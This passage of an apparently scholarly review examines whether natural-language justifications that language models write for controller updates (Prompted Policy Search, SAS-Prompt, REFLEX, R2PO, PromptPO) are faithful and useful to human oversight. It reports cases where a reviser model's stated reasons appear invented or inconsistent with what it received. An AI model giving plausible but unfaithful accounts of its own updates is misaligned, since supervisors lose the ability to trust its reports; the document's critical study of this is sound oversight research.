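# Natural-language justifications of policy updates in learned control systems: are they faithful, and do they help oversight?

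## What would it mean to justify a policy update faithfully?

A controller, such as a thermostat, is the part of a machine that turns what the machine senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, researchers call the controller a *policy*. A *policy update* is a change to the policy's numbers or code meant to improve its performance. A formula usually computes the update, but some recent systems use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model receives the *reward history*, a list of the policies tried so far and their scores, and returns a new policy with a few sentences on why it should do better.

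Those sentences are the *justification*. The language model that writes them is the *optimiser model*, which is separate from the policy that then runs the machine by itself. Zhou, Grover and colleagues (2025) present one such system in *Prompted Policy Search* and call its justifications "an essential feature for domains requiring transparency, safety, and human oversight". That presumes the justifications are connected to how the numbers were produced. A justification is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the update, and most of the difficulty is in working out what that means in a given case. The following example is small enough to compute by hand.

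### A cart, a pole and ten numbers

The task is an old one in control research, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the version people simulate today. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that rolls along a frictionless track. At every step, the controller receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. A run, or *episode*, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Each step earns a *reward* of 1, so an episode's total reward, called its *return*, equals the number of steps it lasted.

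The simplest policy here is linear. It computes one score for pushing left and one for pushing right, then makes the push with the higher score. To compute each score, it multiplies the four sensed numbers by four weights, adds the results, and adds a constant. Each score has its own four weights and constant, so the policy has ten *parameters*, the number Zhou and colleagues use for this task. The full list of parameters is usually written θ.

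Suppose the cart is stationary at the centre while the pole leans 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) to the right and tips further at 0.20 radians per second. In the right-hand score, the angle and angular velocity each have a weight of 1. In the left-hand score, each has a weight of −1, and all other parameters are zero. The right-hand score is then 0.23 and the left-hand score −0.23, so the cart moves right, back under the pole.

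### An update with no reason attached

Now the ten numbers need improving. Write J(θ) for the return the policy earns on average. The textbook method, policy gradient, repeats a single line:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list of ten slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the average return would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The update moves each parameter a little in whichever direction raises the average return, and the learning rate α, a small number, sets the length of the step.

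Getting the slopes takes some work. The policy first has to choose its pushes with probabilities, because a hard left-or-right rule jumps from one push to the other and does not vary smoothly with the weights. *Policy Gradient Methods* applies the common fix to cart-pole: exponentiate each score and divide by the sum. In the example this gives a 61% chance of pushing right. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course, derives the rest. The probability of a whole episode is a product of terms, some belonging to the policy and some to the physics of the cart and pole. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The physics terms do not contain θ, so their slopes are zero and they drop out. What remains is a quantity that a computer can estimate from N recorded episodes:

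∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ(episodes) Σ(steps) ∇log π(a|s) · R

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, and R is the return of the episode. Each push becomes more likely in proportion to the return of its episode.

Take the push to the right from the example, and look only at the right-hand weight on angular velocity. The slope of the log-probability is (1 − 0.61) × 0.20, or about 0.077. If the episode lasted 40 steps, this one push adds about 3.1 to the sum. In an episode of 12 steps it would have added 0.9. Clumsy pushes in a long episode get the same encouragement as good ones, and only averaging over many episodes sorts them out. (A refinement counts only the reward that comes after each push, so that in the 40-step episode the first push gets a multiplier of 40 and the last a multiplier of 1.)

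The weight went up because the sum of 3.1 and many similar terms was positive. This explanation is complete but almost useless to an engineer. The physics dropped out of the formula, so none of its terms represents anything like "the pole was tipping too fast to catch".

Researchers can extract more useful information from the arithmetic. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies PPO, a widely used relative of the method above that limits how far the policy can move in each round of training. It traces PPO's updates to the individual records of states, actions and rewards that drove them. Each record gets an influence score, which measures how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of a chosen quantity, such as the expected return. In a small grid world, the most harmful records tended to carry badly wrong estimates of how good an action had been, often with the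 wrong sign. Removing harmful records improved training, which is decent evidence that the scores measure real influence. The method covers one round of training at a time, and *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea across many. But the engineer gets only a ranked list of records and still has to supply the reason for the update.

Natural-language justifications of policy updates would fill a gap in explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or a single action. There is no separate category for updates. The closest is in an earlier taxonomy that Saulières describes, which has a class for methods that show which past experiences led to an agent's behaviour.

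### Numbers and reasons in one reply

A language model instead generates its ten numbers as text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, meaning a word or a piece of one. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text at the start. Numbers and reasons are both strings of tokens, so a user can request both in one prompt, and the same process produces both. In their prompt, Zhou and colleagues request the new parameters on the first line of the reply and an explanation on the second.

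The model produces the ten numbers before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused them. It could still be faithful, because the computation that led to the numbers may also shape the words that follow. But the numbers are by then part of the model's input, and the words may equally be a plausible continuation of them. Putting the explanation first would allow it to influence the numbers but would not guarantee that it does.

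The model's reply also depends on a random draw. Suppose the model gives a weight of 1.4 a probability of 30% and a weight of 1.3 a probability of 25%, and the draw lands on 1.4. No consideration about poles explains why the reply contains 1.4 and not 1.3. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, makes the related complaint that the same model with the same input can give different outputs and explanations on different runs.

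*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) presents a causal diagram in which the same hidden factors, such as tendencies learned in training and sampling noise, drive both a model's decision and its explanation. Nothing in the diagram forces the explanation to describe the factors that mattered for the decision. The paper covers single decisions, such as a choice between option A and option B, but the diagram also applies to policy updates because the model generates them by the same token-by-token process. An update is harder to explain fully, since ten numbers can change at once and each change may have its own causes.

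### Faithful, correct, plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Policy updates need a third term because a justification usually also makes claims about the task, the scores or the policy, which can be true or false regardless of what produced the update. A justification is *correct* if those claims are true.

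Here is an invented justification for the cart:

> Raised the weight on the pole's angular velocity from 1.0 to 1.4, because higher values have gone with longer episodes.

The justification makes two claims. The first is that higher values have gone with longer episodes, which anyone with the reward history can check. The second, expressed by the word "because", is that this pattern produced the 1.4, and the reward history can't establish that. Depending on the circumstances, the same sentence can have some of the three properties without the others.

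- **Faithful only.** The optimiser model's computation did turn on the scores, but it got them backwards, and the episodes with higher weights were in fact shorter. The misreading produced the 1.4 and the sentence reports it. An engineer with the list open sees the error at once and is not persuaded.
- **Correct only.** The trend is real. But the model would have output 1.4 whatever the history contained, because its training data included worked solutions to cart-pole. The engineer, who knows how much scores on this task jump about, thinks a trend over five trials means nothing.
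- **Plausible only.** There is no trend, and the number came from the training data as before. The reader does not open the history. Reacting to how fast the pole is falling sounds like good sense, so the reader nods and moves on.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge's mistake remains even if the prediction is correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

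Asking people whether a justification seems faithful does not test whether it is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the system reached its answers.

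They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation leaves things out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. This argument seems especially apt for updates. If all ten parameters changed and the justification mentions only one, it may explain that one well and omit the other nine, which a single verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" would hide.

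Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think Jacovi and Goldberg leave the operational details too loose, and propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is much easier to measure than whether an explanation matches the model's inner process, but it is a somewhat different property, because an explanation could help with prediction by describing a regularity in the model's behaviour while getting the cause wrong. There is still no agreed way to measure whether an explanation gets the cause right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

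### The choice and the controller

Policy updates make the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues ambiguous, because the related inputs could be inputs to the optimiser model or to the policy. The optimiser model takes a prompt containing a reward history, while the policy takes four numbers from the cart. An engineer who asks for an explanation of an update may want to know why the optimiser model output these parameters or what the cart will now do, and answering one question does not answer the other.

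For a policy this small, a language model is almost unnecessary for answering the second question, because anyone can put a state into the ten-parameter rule and calculate the push. Predicting a whole episode requires a simulator, since each push changes the next state, but cart-pole simulators are free. Neither the calculation nor the simulation explains why the weight is 1.4.

Conversely, a justification can be faithful without describing the cart's behaviour. For example, "Chose 1.4 because the instructions forbid repeating earlier values, and 1.0 and 2.0 were taken" could be an entirely faithful account of the choice.

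A result from Zhou and colleagues shows how this could mislead a supervisor. In Frozen Lake, a simulated grid of slippery ice with holes in it, an episode scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. When the prompt described the task, including the slippery ice, the optimiser model produced a policy that headed steadily for the goal as if the agent would never slip. The policy looked sensible but averaged 0.19, while the same method averaged 0.57 when it worked from scores alone. If the first policy had come with the justification "Moves toward the goal while avoiding the holes," that might have described exactly what shaped the update, but it would have been wrong most of the time about what the agent would do on the ice.

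Which question matters more depends on the job. Someone approving a single update before it goes into a machine mainly needs the forecast, and can get much of it by simulating the new policy without reading the justification. Someone who leaves the optimiser model to run for 400 rounds, as Zhou and colleagues do, has more reason to care what the model responds to. Updates based on the scores should adapt when the cart gets heavier, but updates based on remembered solutions to the standard task may not. In the second case, a justification that attributes the updates to the scores would hide the problem until the cart changed.

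## How does Prompted Policy Search change a controller and explain the change?

Prompted Policy Search (ProPS) puts very little between the language model and the controller, so it is a good system in which to study justifications. Zhou and colleagues presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. An earlier system partly from the same laboratory, *SAS-Prompt* (2025), also has a language model interpret past robot behaviour and propose new parameters within one prompt. The ProPS update is:

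θ ← LLM(Γ, P)

As before, θ is the policy's list of parameters, Γ is the reward history, and P is the prompt, here meaning the fixed instructions that go with the history. The policy gradient formula had a slope for each parameter, which anyone with the recorded episodes could recompute. ProPS calls a language model instead. The main experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### One round of the loop

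At the start of each round, a program inserts the reward history into the prompt and sends the prompt to the optimiser model. The model replies with new parameters and a justification. The program copies the parameters into the policy, runs the policy for 20 episodes, and adds the parameters and their score to the history. A trial lasts 400 rounds, or 8,000 episodes.

Zhou and colleagues use linear policies, such as the ten-parameter one for cart-pole, when the sensed quantities vary continuously. When the machine can only be in a limited number of situations, the policy is a table that lists one action for each situation. Frozen Lake has 16 squares and four moves, so its policy is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 3, and there are about 4.3 billion possible lists.

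The full prompt for a linear policy describes the task as maximizing a mathematical function, f(params). Each parameter must lie between −6.0 and 6.0 with one decimal place, so it has 121 possible values. Ten parameters have roughly 7 × 10²⁰ combinations, of which a trial tests 400. The prompt also bans repeats, sets a step size for exploration, and gives the approximate score of the best possible policy. If the scores so far fall short of that figure, the model is supposed to explore rather than refine what it has. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (Irshayyid, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that people generally don't know the best achievable score of a real system in advance.

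The reward history lists sets of parameters and their scores, but not what the machine did to earn those scores. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the parameters −2.1, −1.6 and −2.6 scored −116.18, while 4.1, −2.4 and −4.4 scored −5,611.77.

In this plain version, the prompt for linear policies states that the parameters represent a linear policy and that f is its reward per episode, so Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate when they describe it as withholding all information about the task. A model trained on a lot of reinforcement learning code might recognise cart-pole from a linear policy with ten parameters and a best score of 500, though Zhou and colleagues do not test for this. A second version, ProPS+, adds a description of the task in words. For cart-pole, it covers the cart and pole, the meaning of the four sensed numbers, the two pushes, the policy's formula and the reward.

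### How well the search works

Zhou and colleagues compared ProPS with seven established reinforcement learning algorithms on 15 simulated tasks. Each method had ten trials, and its result is the best score it reached in each trial, averaged over the ten. ProPS+ came top on eight tasks, if one counts a tie with two of the algorithms on a small maze. These six tasks show the range:

| Task | Best established algorithm | ProPS | ProPS+ |
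|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 465 | 478 | 500 |
| Nim (a game of removing sticks) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Swimmer (a three-link swimming robot) | 53 | 219 | 227 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Walker (a two-legged robot) | 519 | 147 | 127 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 3,609 | 128 | 148 |

The best score from each trial doesn't show how the search behaved along the way. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, reran both versions as baselines for their own method, which adds a second model call to examine recorded episodes. They used gpt-oss, a smaller open model from OpenAI, and half as many episodes. On cart-pole, the best policies from plain ProPS averaged 428, but the average over all the policies it tried was 258. Each of those policies came from a prompt that asks for a detailed explanation, so a supervisor reading along would have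 seen reasons for many bad controllers.

ProPS is also not the strongest optimiser of its general type. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate policies and favour the better ones, need no gradients either. Zhou and colleagues compared ProPS with one such method, which scored 939 on Walker and 0.78 on Frozen Lake. They do not claim that ProPS beats all existing methods, and present its main contribution as showing that a language model can optimise a policy directly while combining numbers with language. Much of the case for using ProPS therefore depends on what the language adds.

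The policies are also small. The main experiments stop at about 100 parameters, whereas the neural networks in modern reinforcement learning can have millions. When Zhou and colleagues gave the optimiser model a 375-parameter network for Swimmer, the average best score was 38, compared with 219 for the linear policy. Irshayyid and colleagues reached 782 parameters after changing both the feedback and the history, but still used linear policies.

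### Language in and language out

Zhou and colleagues call the justifications "an essential feature", and later say the same of natural-language communication between users and the optimiser in general. Their examples for the later claim are healthcare, robotics, space applications and rescue operations. They also suggest viewing the justifications as "textual gradients", meaning plain-language accounts of how and why the parameters change, and compare them with TextGrad, an earlier method that improves AI systems through written feedback.

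According to Zhou and colleagues, the model's justifications identify trends in how particular parameters, or combinations of them, affect the reward. The direct evidence for this is one example, a justification highlighted in an appendix that shows a cart-pole run of 250 rounds. They do not report checking the trends against the reward history or testing whether the trends were related to the parameters the model chose. The work involved no human subjects, so it provides no evidence on whether the justifications help a reader.

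Zhou and colleagues also tested how language from people affects the optimiser model. In Cliff Walking, an agent must cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. When they added a hint to the prompt that named the right move for particular squares, the optimiser model found an optimal policy in every trial. When they removed the parts of the hint that tied the advice to numbered squares and actions, the success rate fell to 50% and the average score fell to −114.6, below the −96.4 that ProPS+ achieved with no hint. Because this intervention changed only the hint and held the rest of the prompt fixed, it is good evidence that words in the prompt affect the update. They did not run a comparable test on the words in the model's reply.

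Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the search did when they limited the history to its most recent entries, which bears indirectly on justifications that cite the scores. With only one entry, the reward levelled off at around 100, and with the whole history it reached 200. They attribute these figures to Mountain Car, but by their own description no policy can score above 100 on that task. The figures look more like Swimmer's. If only the task label is wrong, the result shows that the optimiser model uses past scores over a whole trial, but not whether the scores produced any particular update or which of them mattered.

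### Parameters first, reasons second

The prompt requires the parameters on line 1 and the explanation on line 2, with no other text. Zhou and colleagues had another language model rephrase the prompt in three ways to test whether the wording affected the search, and all three versions kept the parameters before the explanation.

The explanation therefore comes too late to have caused the parameters in the same reply, and GPT-4o writes no separate reasoning beforehand that could have caused them. The explanation doesn't inform the next update either, because the printed history holds only parameters and scores. Irshayyid and colleagues, restating the method in their own notation, define the update as the parameter list that the program extracts from the reply. If the program deleted the explanation on line 2 of every reply on arrival, the search would continue unchanged.

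That conclusion would be wrong if the program also kept the model's earlier replies in its input, as a chatbot does, because old justifications could then affect new parameters. The prompt describes a back-and-forth exchange, so this is possible. But the published template supplies the history again each round, along with the current round number, and the formula does not include earlier explanations. Abu Hara and colleagues likewise describe ProPS as working from parameters and rewards.

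Gemini-2.5-Flash, which Zhou and colleagues tried on two tasks, and gpt-oss can both reason in writing before they reply. This reasoning trace comes early enough to influence the parameters. The justification on line 2 still comes too late to do so, though it might summarise the trace well. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to write its reasoning before its policy. The training rewarded a correctly formatted reply, a high-scoring policy, and an improvement on the policy in the prompt. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was accurate.

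In early trials, Zhou and colleagues found that the search improved when they asked for reasons as well as parameters, although they give no figures. If the parameters came first in those trials too, the written reasons can't explain the improvement, but the request for them might, because it is already in the prompt when the model writes the parameters. Zhou and colleagues also mention, again without figures, that changing the order of the reply sometimes made the results worse.

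The order within line 1 also matters, because the model writes the ten cart-pole parameters one at a time and each becomes part of the input for the next. The tenth may depend as much on the first nine as on the scores. A justification that presents all ten as a single decision leaves this out.

This weakens the comparison between justifications and gradients. A wrong gradient produces a wrong update, but ProPS would work equally well if every justification were false.

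### What a justification can be about

The history with the score of −5,611.77 fits the version of Mountain Car in which the policy sets how hard the car pushes. Reaching the flag earns 100 points, and every step subtracts a tenth of the square of the force. An episode has at most 999 steps, so losing 5,600 points requires a typical force of about 7.5 or more. The engine's limit is 1, so the policy was requesting several times the force the engine could deliver, and the simulator based the penalty on the requested force.

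An engineer would want that explanation, but plain ProPS gives the optimiser model no basis for it, because the prompt contains neither the reward formula nor the engine's limit. From the numbers alone, a model could at most report a pattern, such as a terrible score when a large first parameter was combined with a large negative third one. If a justification from plain ProPS mentions engines or poles, the model must have guessed which task it was working on and drawn those details from its training.

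The model can also take its reasons from the prompt. An invented example is "Moved to an untested region because the scores are still well below the optimum." The prompt states the optimum and advises exploring when scores are below it. The justification may be faithful, since the model may have followed that advice. But it would fit almost any update in the first hundred rounds, and it gives a supervisor no information about the new controller.

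Even with a full task description, the parameters are hard to explain one at a time. The cart-pole policy compares a score for pushing left with a score for pushing right, so only the difference between the two matters. If an update raises the weight on angular velocity by 1 in both scores, two of the ten parameters change but the cart behaves exactly as it did before. Justifying that update with "Raised the right-hand weight on angular velocity so that the cart reacts faster to a falling pole" would sound sensible but be wrong, because the cart's reactions haven't changed.

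Irshayyid and colleagues are concerned that a company using a cloud-based language model has to send it the company's own controller. Before each request, their program therefore multiplies every parameter by its own secret positive factor, and it divides the factors out of the reply. If the factor for the weight on angular velocity is 2, a justification that describes a rise from 1.0 to 1.4 refers to a real change from 0.5 to 0.7. Positive factors preserve the direction of a change, but they may not preserve which of two weights is larger. If the factor for the pole's angle is 0.5, a disguised weight of 1.0 on that angle stands for a real weight of 2.0. The disguised weight is smaller than the 1.4 on angular velocity, but the real weight is nearly three times the real 0.7.

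Prompted Policy Search also shortens the history to the highest-scoring policies, ten of them in one version, so the optimiser model no longer receives most of the failures. If it justifies an update by citing earlier failures, the evidence for that claim may not have been in its input.

Random projection breaks the connection with the machine almost completely. Zhou and colleagues tried it as a way to handle neural networks, which have too many weights for the model to set individually. The model chooses a short list of numbers, z, and the program computes the network's weights from it:

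θ = Qz

Q is a table of numbers with one row for each weight and one column for each entry of z. The program fills Q at random, adjusts it so that the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and then keeps it fixed throughout the search. Each entry of z therefore affects many weights at once. For a layer with four weights, a column of Q might be 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Raising the matching entry of z by 0.4 would lower the second weight by 0.2 and raise the other three by 0.2.

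Zhou and colleagues tested this on Swimmer with a two-layer network, using five entries of z for each layer. The search reached an average reward of 150, while the best of three established algorithms reached 71.8 with the same network. So the search can work well on coordinates that have no physical meaning. A justification for such an update, say "increased the third value because higher values have scored better", could be faithful and correct without helping anyone understand how the robot swims. An engineer could multiply by Q to see which weights had changed, but would still have to work out how those changes affect the robot.

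### The slippery ice

Task descriptions give the optimiser model physical facts to use, and they improved results on most of the 15 tasks, but not on Frozen Lake. In the standard version of Frozen Lake, the agent moves in the chosen direction only one time in three, and otherwise slides to one side or the other, never backwards. The safest move next to a hole is therefore directly away from it, even if that means walking into the edge of the grid, which looks like a mistake to anyone who forgets about the slipping.

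When the prompt described the task, GPT-4o's policy ignored the slipping, while the policy it found from scores alone avoided most of the danger. Zhou and colleagues infer the model's false assumption from the first policy's low score and a grid of its moves. They print no justification for that policy, so readers can't tell whether the model's stated reasons would have revealed the mistake or hidden it.

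Task descriptions do not always lead to this mistake. When Abu Hara and colleagues reran the experiment with gpt-oss, adding the description raised the score from 0.24 with plain ProPS to 0.90 with ProPS+. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the policies perform, because each trial reports the best of 200 scores, and each score averages only 20 episodes that either succeed or fail, so luck can easily move it by 0.1. But both versions were scored this way, and the gap between them is far too wide for luck to explain.

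## Do the words influence the update in other systems?

Deleting the justifications from ProPS would not affect its search. Other systems put text where it could affect the update, or make the update itself readable so it needs less explanation.

### Analysis before the numbers

In *SAS-Prompt*, a language model tunes a table tennis robot, a six-jointed arm on two rails. An existing controller can hit the ball but can't aim it. The controller sends a velocity to each of eight motors, and the language model chooses eight multipliers, labelled a to h, that scale those velocities. A person states the goal in plain language, such as hitting the ball as far right as possible, instead of writing a reward formula. The model also receives records of earlier shots, which list the multipliers, the landing point, and the positions of the paddle and ball at each time step.

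Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues set out four steps in one prompt. The model summarises the shots in a table, picks the shot closest to the goal, analyses the effect of each multiplier, and then proposes eight new values.

The model's analysis is already part of its input when it writes those values. If the analysis includes the claim that raising g sends the ball further right, a higher g may become more probable. But the original records are still in the input too, so the model could derive the values from them without using the analysis.

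The loop improves the robot's aim. On the real robot, the first 24 shots all landed in a narrow strip on the left of the table, and by the fourteenth round the robot reliably hit the far right. In simulation, after 30 rounds, shots at a target in the left corner landed an average of 0.34 metres away, down from 1.28 metres.

*SAS-Prompt* calls this explainable policy search and presents the justifications as a key advantage. In an early round, the model lowered e and g slightly "to potentially control forward momentum". By round 14, its analysis was that raising g consistently moved the ball to the right. If the later analysis is correct, the earlier change to g worked against the goal. The prompt describes the eight parameters only as controlling a robot, so the remark about momentum was at best an inference from the records.

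The analysis can also start from a misreading. In a separate test of the first two steps, the model had to find which of 100 recorded shots best fitted a stated goal. It picked the best shot 39% of the time and one of the ten best 84% of the time.

The numerical evidence in *SAS-Prompt* comes from a different, simpler prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, tried to minimise two standard test functions, each with either two or eight inputs. These are the average values after 100 steps, where lower is better:

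| Method | Ackley, 2 inputs | Rastrigin, 2 inputs | Ackley, 8 inputs | Rastrigin, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11.26 | 44.07 | 17.20 | 598.80 |
| Adam | 6.22 | 23.14 | 15.10 | 268.93 |
| Nelder-Mead | 8.14 | 23.26 | 15.54 | 426.42 |
| Language model | 4.38 | 9.02 | 13.71 | 340.87 |

Adam, a common method for training neural networks, uses a function's slopes, while Nelder-Mead uses only its values. The language model beat Nelder-Mead on all four problems and Adam on three. On their project page, Ben Amor and colleagues limit their claim that the model is competitive to problems with up to eight dimensions.

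The simpler prompt asked for each number before its explanation, as ProPS later did. The table is therefore evidence that a language model can optimise, but not that analysing first helps. *SAS-Prompt* reports no run of the table-tennis prompt without the analysis step.

*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) compares a coding agent that sets up engineering simulations with and without an instruction to reflect on the files before running the solver. The agent succeeded on 106 of 110 cases either way, which the paper attributes to the agent already checking its own work without being told to. This agent doesn't update policies, and a 96% success rate leaves little room for improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that asking a system to write something improves what it does next.

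### A diagnosis that a second call has to rely on

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) uses two model calls to update controllers, which are short programs. After a controller has run, the first call receives an image summarising its behaviour and writes a diagnosis of what failed and why. The second call receives the diagnosis, the old program and some stored code snippets, and writes a new program. It never receives the image, so the image can affect the new program only through the written diagnosis.

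Wang compared this with a version in which the second call received only the scores, with no diagnosis, and the system used the saved calls to write more programs. With a limit of 100 calls, REFLEX solved three control tasks after a median of 13, 20 and 24 calls, while the version without a diagnosis needed 28, 46 and 43. This is good evidence that the diagnoses mattered, but it is less clear how. The system also uses the diagnosis as a search query to find relevant code snippets, so the diagnosis may help by retrieving better code rather than by giving the second call an explanation of what went wrong. The advantage also takes time to appear, since with a limit of only 20 calls on one of the tasks, each version solved six runs out of ten.

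Words can influence an update without being a faithful account of it. The diagnosis might be late braking, while the second call fixes something else. Wang's system logs the diagnosis, the snippets and the new program together, so an engineer can check for such a mismatch. However, the system relies on the model's own report of which snippets it used in the second call. It rates only those snippets, by whether the new program scored better, so the ratings will be wrong if the reports are unfaithful.

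### Reasons from a model that has the episodes

R2PO, a method from Abu Hara and colleagues, also uses two calls. The first call proposes parameters from the reward history, as in ProPS. The program then runs the policy for 20 episodes. The second call, here called the *reviser*, receives a description of the task, the median episode in full, and statistics such as the success rate and the shortest and longest episodes. Its prompt includes an instruction to change little or nothing if the policy is already close to the best achievable score. The program tests the revised parameters and keeps whichever version scores higher.

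To find out which parts of the method matter, Abu Hara and colleagues ran several altered versions. These are the average scores over the whole search:

| Version | Cart-pole | Inverted pendulum | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proposals from scores alone, keep the better | 338 | 466 | 131 |
| One call that drafts, critiques and revises, no episodes | 418 | 127 | 55 |
| Reviser with one episode, always keep the revision | 378 | 141 | 111 |
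| Reviser with one episode, keep the better | 416 | 380 | 170 |
| Reviser with best, worst and median episodes, keep the better | 432 | 194 | 110 |
| Full method | 475 | 756 | 260 |

Extra calls alone don't explain the gains, and discarding bad revisions helps. On Frozen Lake, the full method's best score was only slightly higher than that of ProPS with a task description (0.93 against 0.90), but the average over the search rose from 0.37 to 0.62.

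None of the altered versions tests whether the reviser's stated reasons matter. As in ProPS, the reviser writes its reasons after the parameters, and they are not added to the history, so they could be deleted without changing any update.

### What the reviser's text revealed

Abu Hara and colleagues used the reviser's text as evidence about its behaviour. When the reviser received the best, worst and median episodes, it often tried to fix the worst one even though the policy usually worked well. They call this *salience bias* and report that it explains 76.6% of the cart-pole revisions that lowered the score.

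Abu Hara and colleagues reached this figure by scanning the text of 1,000 revisions, of which 304 lowered the score. They counted a harmful revision as salience bias if its text mentioned the worst episode and that episode had scored below the median. On cart-pole, the second condition held for all 304, so the 76.6%, or 233 revisions, is only the share of harmful revisions whose text mentioned the worst episode. They give no matching figure for the other 696 revisions. If the reviser mentioned the worst episode just as often when its changes helped, as it may have, the mentions would not explain why other changes did harm. The reviser also wrote the text after the parameters, and a failed episode is an obvious thing to cite even if something else led to the change.

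Some of their other evidence does not depend on the text. In a version of Pong with a maximum score of 3, revisions raised the score by 0.62 on average when the worst episode scored the same as the median one, but lowered it by 0.35 when the best episode did. This fits salience bias, but policies in the second group were often strong already, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

A more direct test changes what the reviser receives. The full method replaces the best and worst episodes with statistics, and it cut the share of harmful revisions on cart-pole from 30% to 14%. But it also adds the instruction to leave strong policies alone, so either change could explain the drop. When Abu Hara and colleagues switched that instruction off, the average cart-pole score was 438, barely above the three-episode version's 432. On Pong, the scores were 2.40 and 1.83. The worst episode may well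 have misled the reviser on Pong, but on cart-pole, the source of the 76.6% figure, most of the improvement seems to come from the instruction. These averages could understate the damage from harmful revisions, however, because the program discards revisions that score lower.

A supervisor could still have found warning signs in individual justifications. One Pong policy averaged 2.75 out of 3. The reviser said it was addressing a rare failure, present in only one episode, yet it reworked the whole set of weights, and the average fell to 0.15. A supervisor who read this justification before the new policy ran could reasonably have objected, whether or not it was faithful, that the stated reason didn't justify so large a change.

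Another justification looks invented. A cart-pole policy lasted the full 500 steps in 19 of 20 episodes and 303 steps in the other. The reviser attributed this failure to a weak push to the right while the pole was leaning and the cart was moving. According to the method's published description, the reviser received the length of that episode but not what happened in it.

The reviser then raised one weight, which it said linked the cart's velocity to the left push. Another of the printed cart-pole justifications lists the weights in an order that would make the same weight link the cart's position to the right push, so at least one of the two descriptions is wrong. The average score rose from 490.15 to 493.70. A single episode lasting 71 steps longer would be enough to produce that gain.

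### Reflections carried into the next round

Text can also influence an update if it stays in the prompt for the next one. Reflexion (2023) is an early example. Abu Hara and colleagues describe it as a language model that attempts a task, turns the feedback into written reflections, and keeps these in memory for its next attempt. The model is itself the policy, so there is no separate controller to update. TextGrad (2024) also relies on written feedback. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) compare their own system with both, and note that TextGrad's experiments did not cover tasks where the outcome depends on a series of decisions.

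Their system, PromptPO, applies the idea to controllers written in Python. The optimiser model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, receives code that defines what the controller senses, which actions it can take, and how it earns reward. It does not receive the rules for how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the model writes ten candidate controllers, the system runs them all, and the model writes three or four sentences about the best one. These reflections stay in the prompt, along with the best controllers from earlier rounds.

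A reflection in one round can therefore influence the controllers in the next, but it isn't quite a justification. The model is prompted to compare the latest score with earlier ones and relate the result to the reward, not to explain why it made a change. Much of what a reflection must contain is already in the scores. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill do not report running the system without reflections. In their five randomly generated grid worlds, the best controller came from the first round, before the model had written any reflections.

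PromptPO matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning method on 15 of 19 tasks, often with far fewer trials. Two of the 15 were grid worlds that neither approach solved. PromptPO lost on four tasks, all with simulated machines where the controller sets forces or torques directly, such as a one-legged hopper. It did well on a robot arm whose actions are small movements of the hand. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that current models struggle with fine-grained continuous control. Justifications may have a similar limit, since it is easier to explain in words why a hand should move left than why a controller should apply a particular sequence of torques.

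### Code instead of a justification

When the policy is code, an engineer can read the update itself. Here is an invented controller for the cart and pole:

`push right if angle + 0.5 * angular_velocity > 0, otherwise push left`

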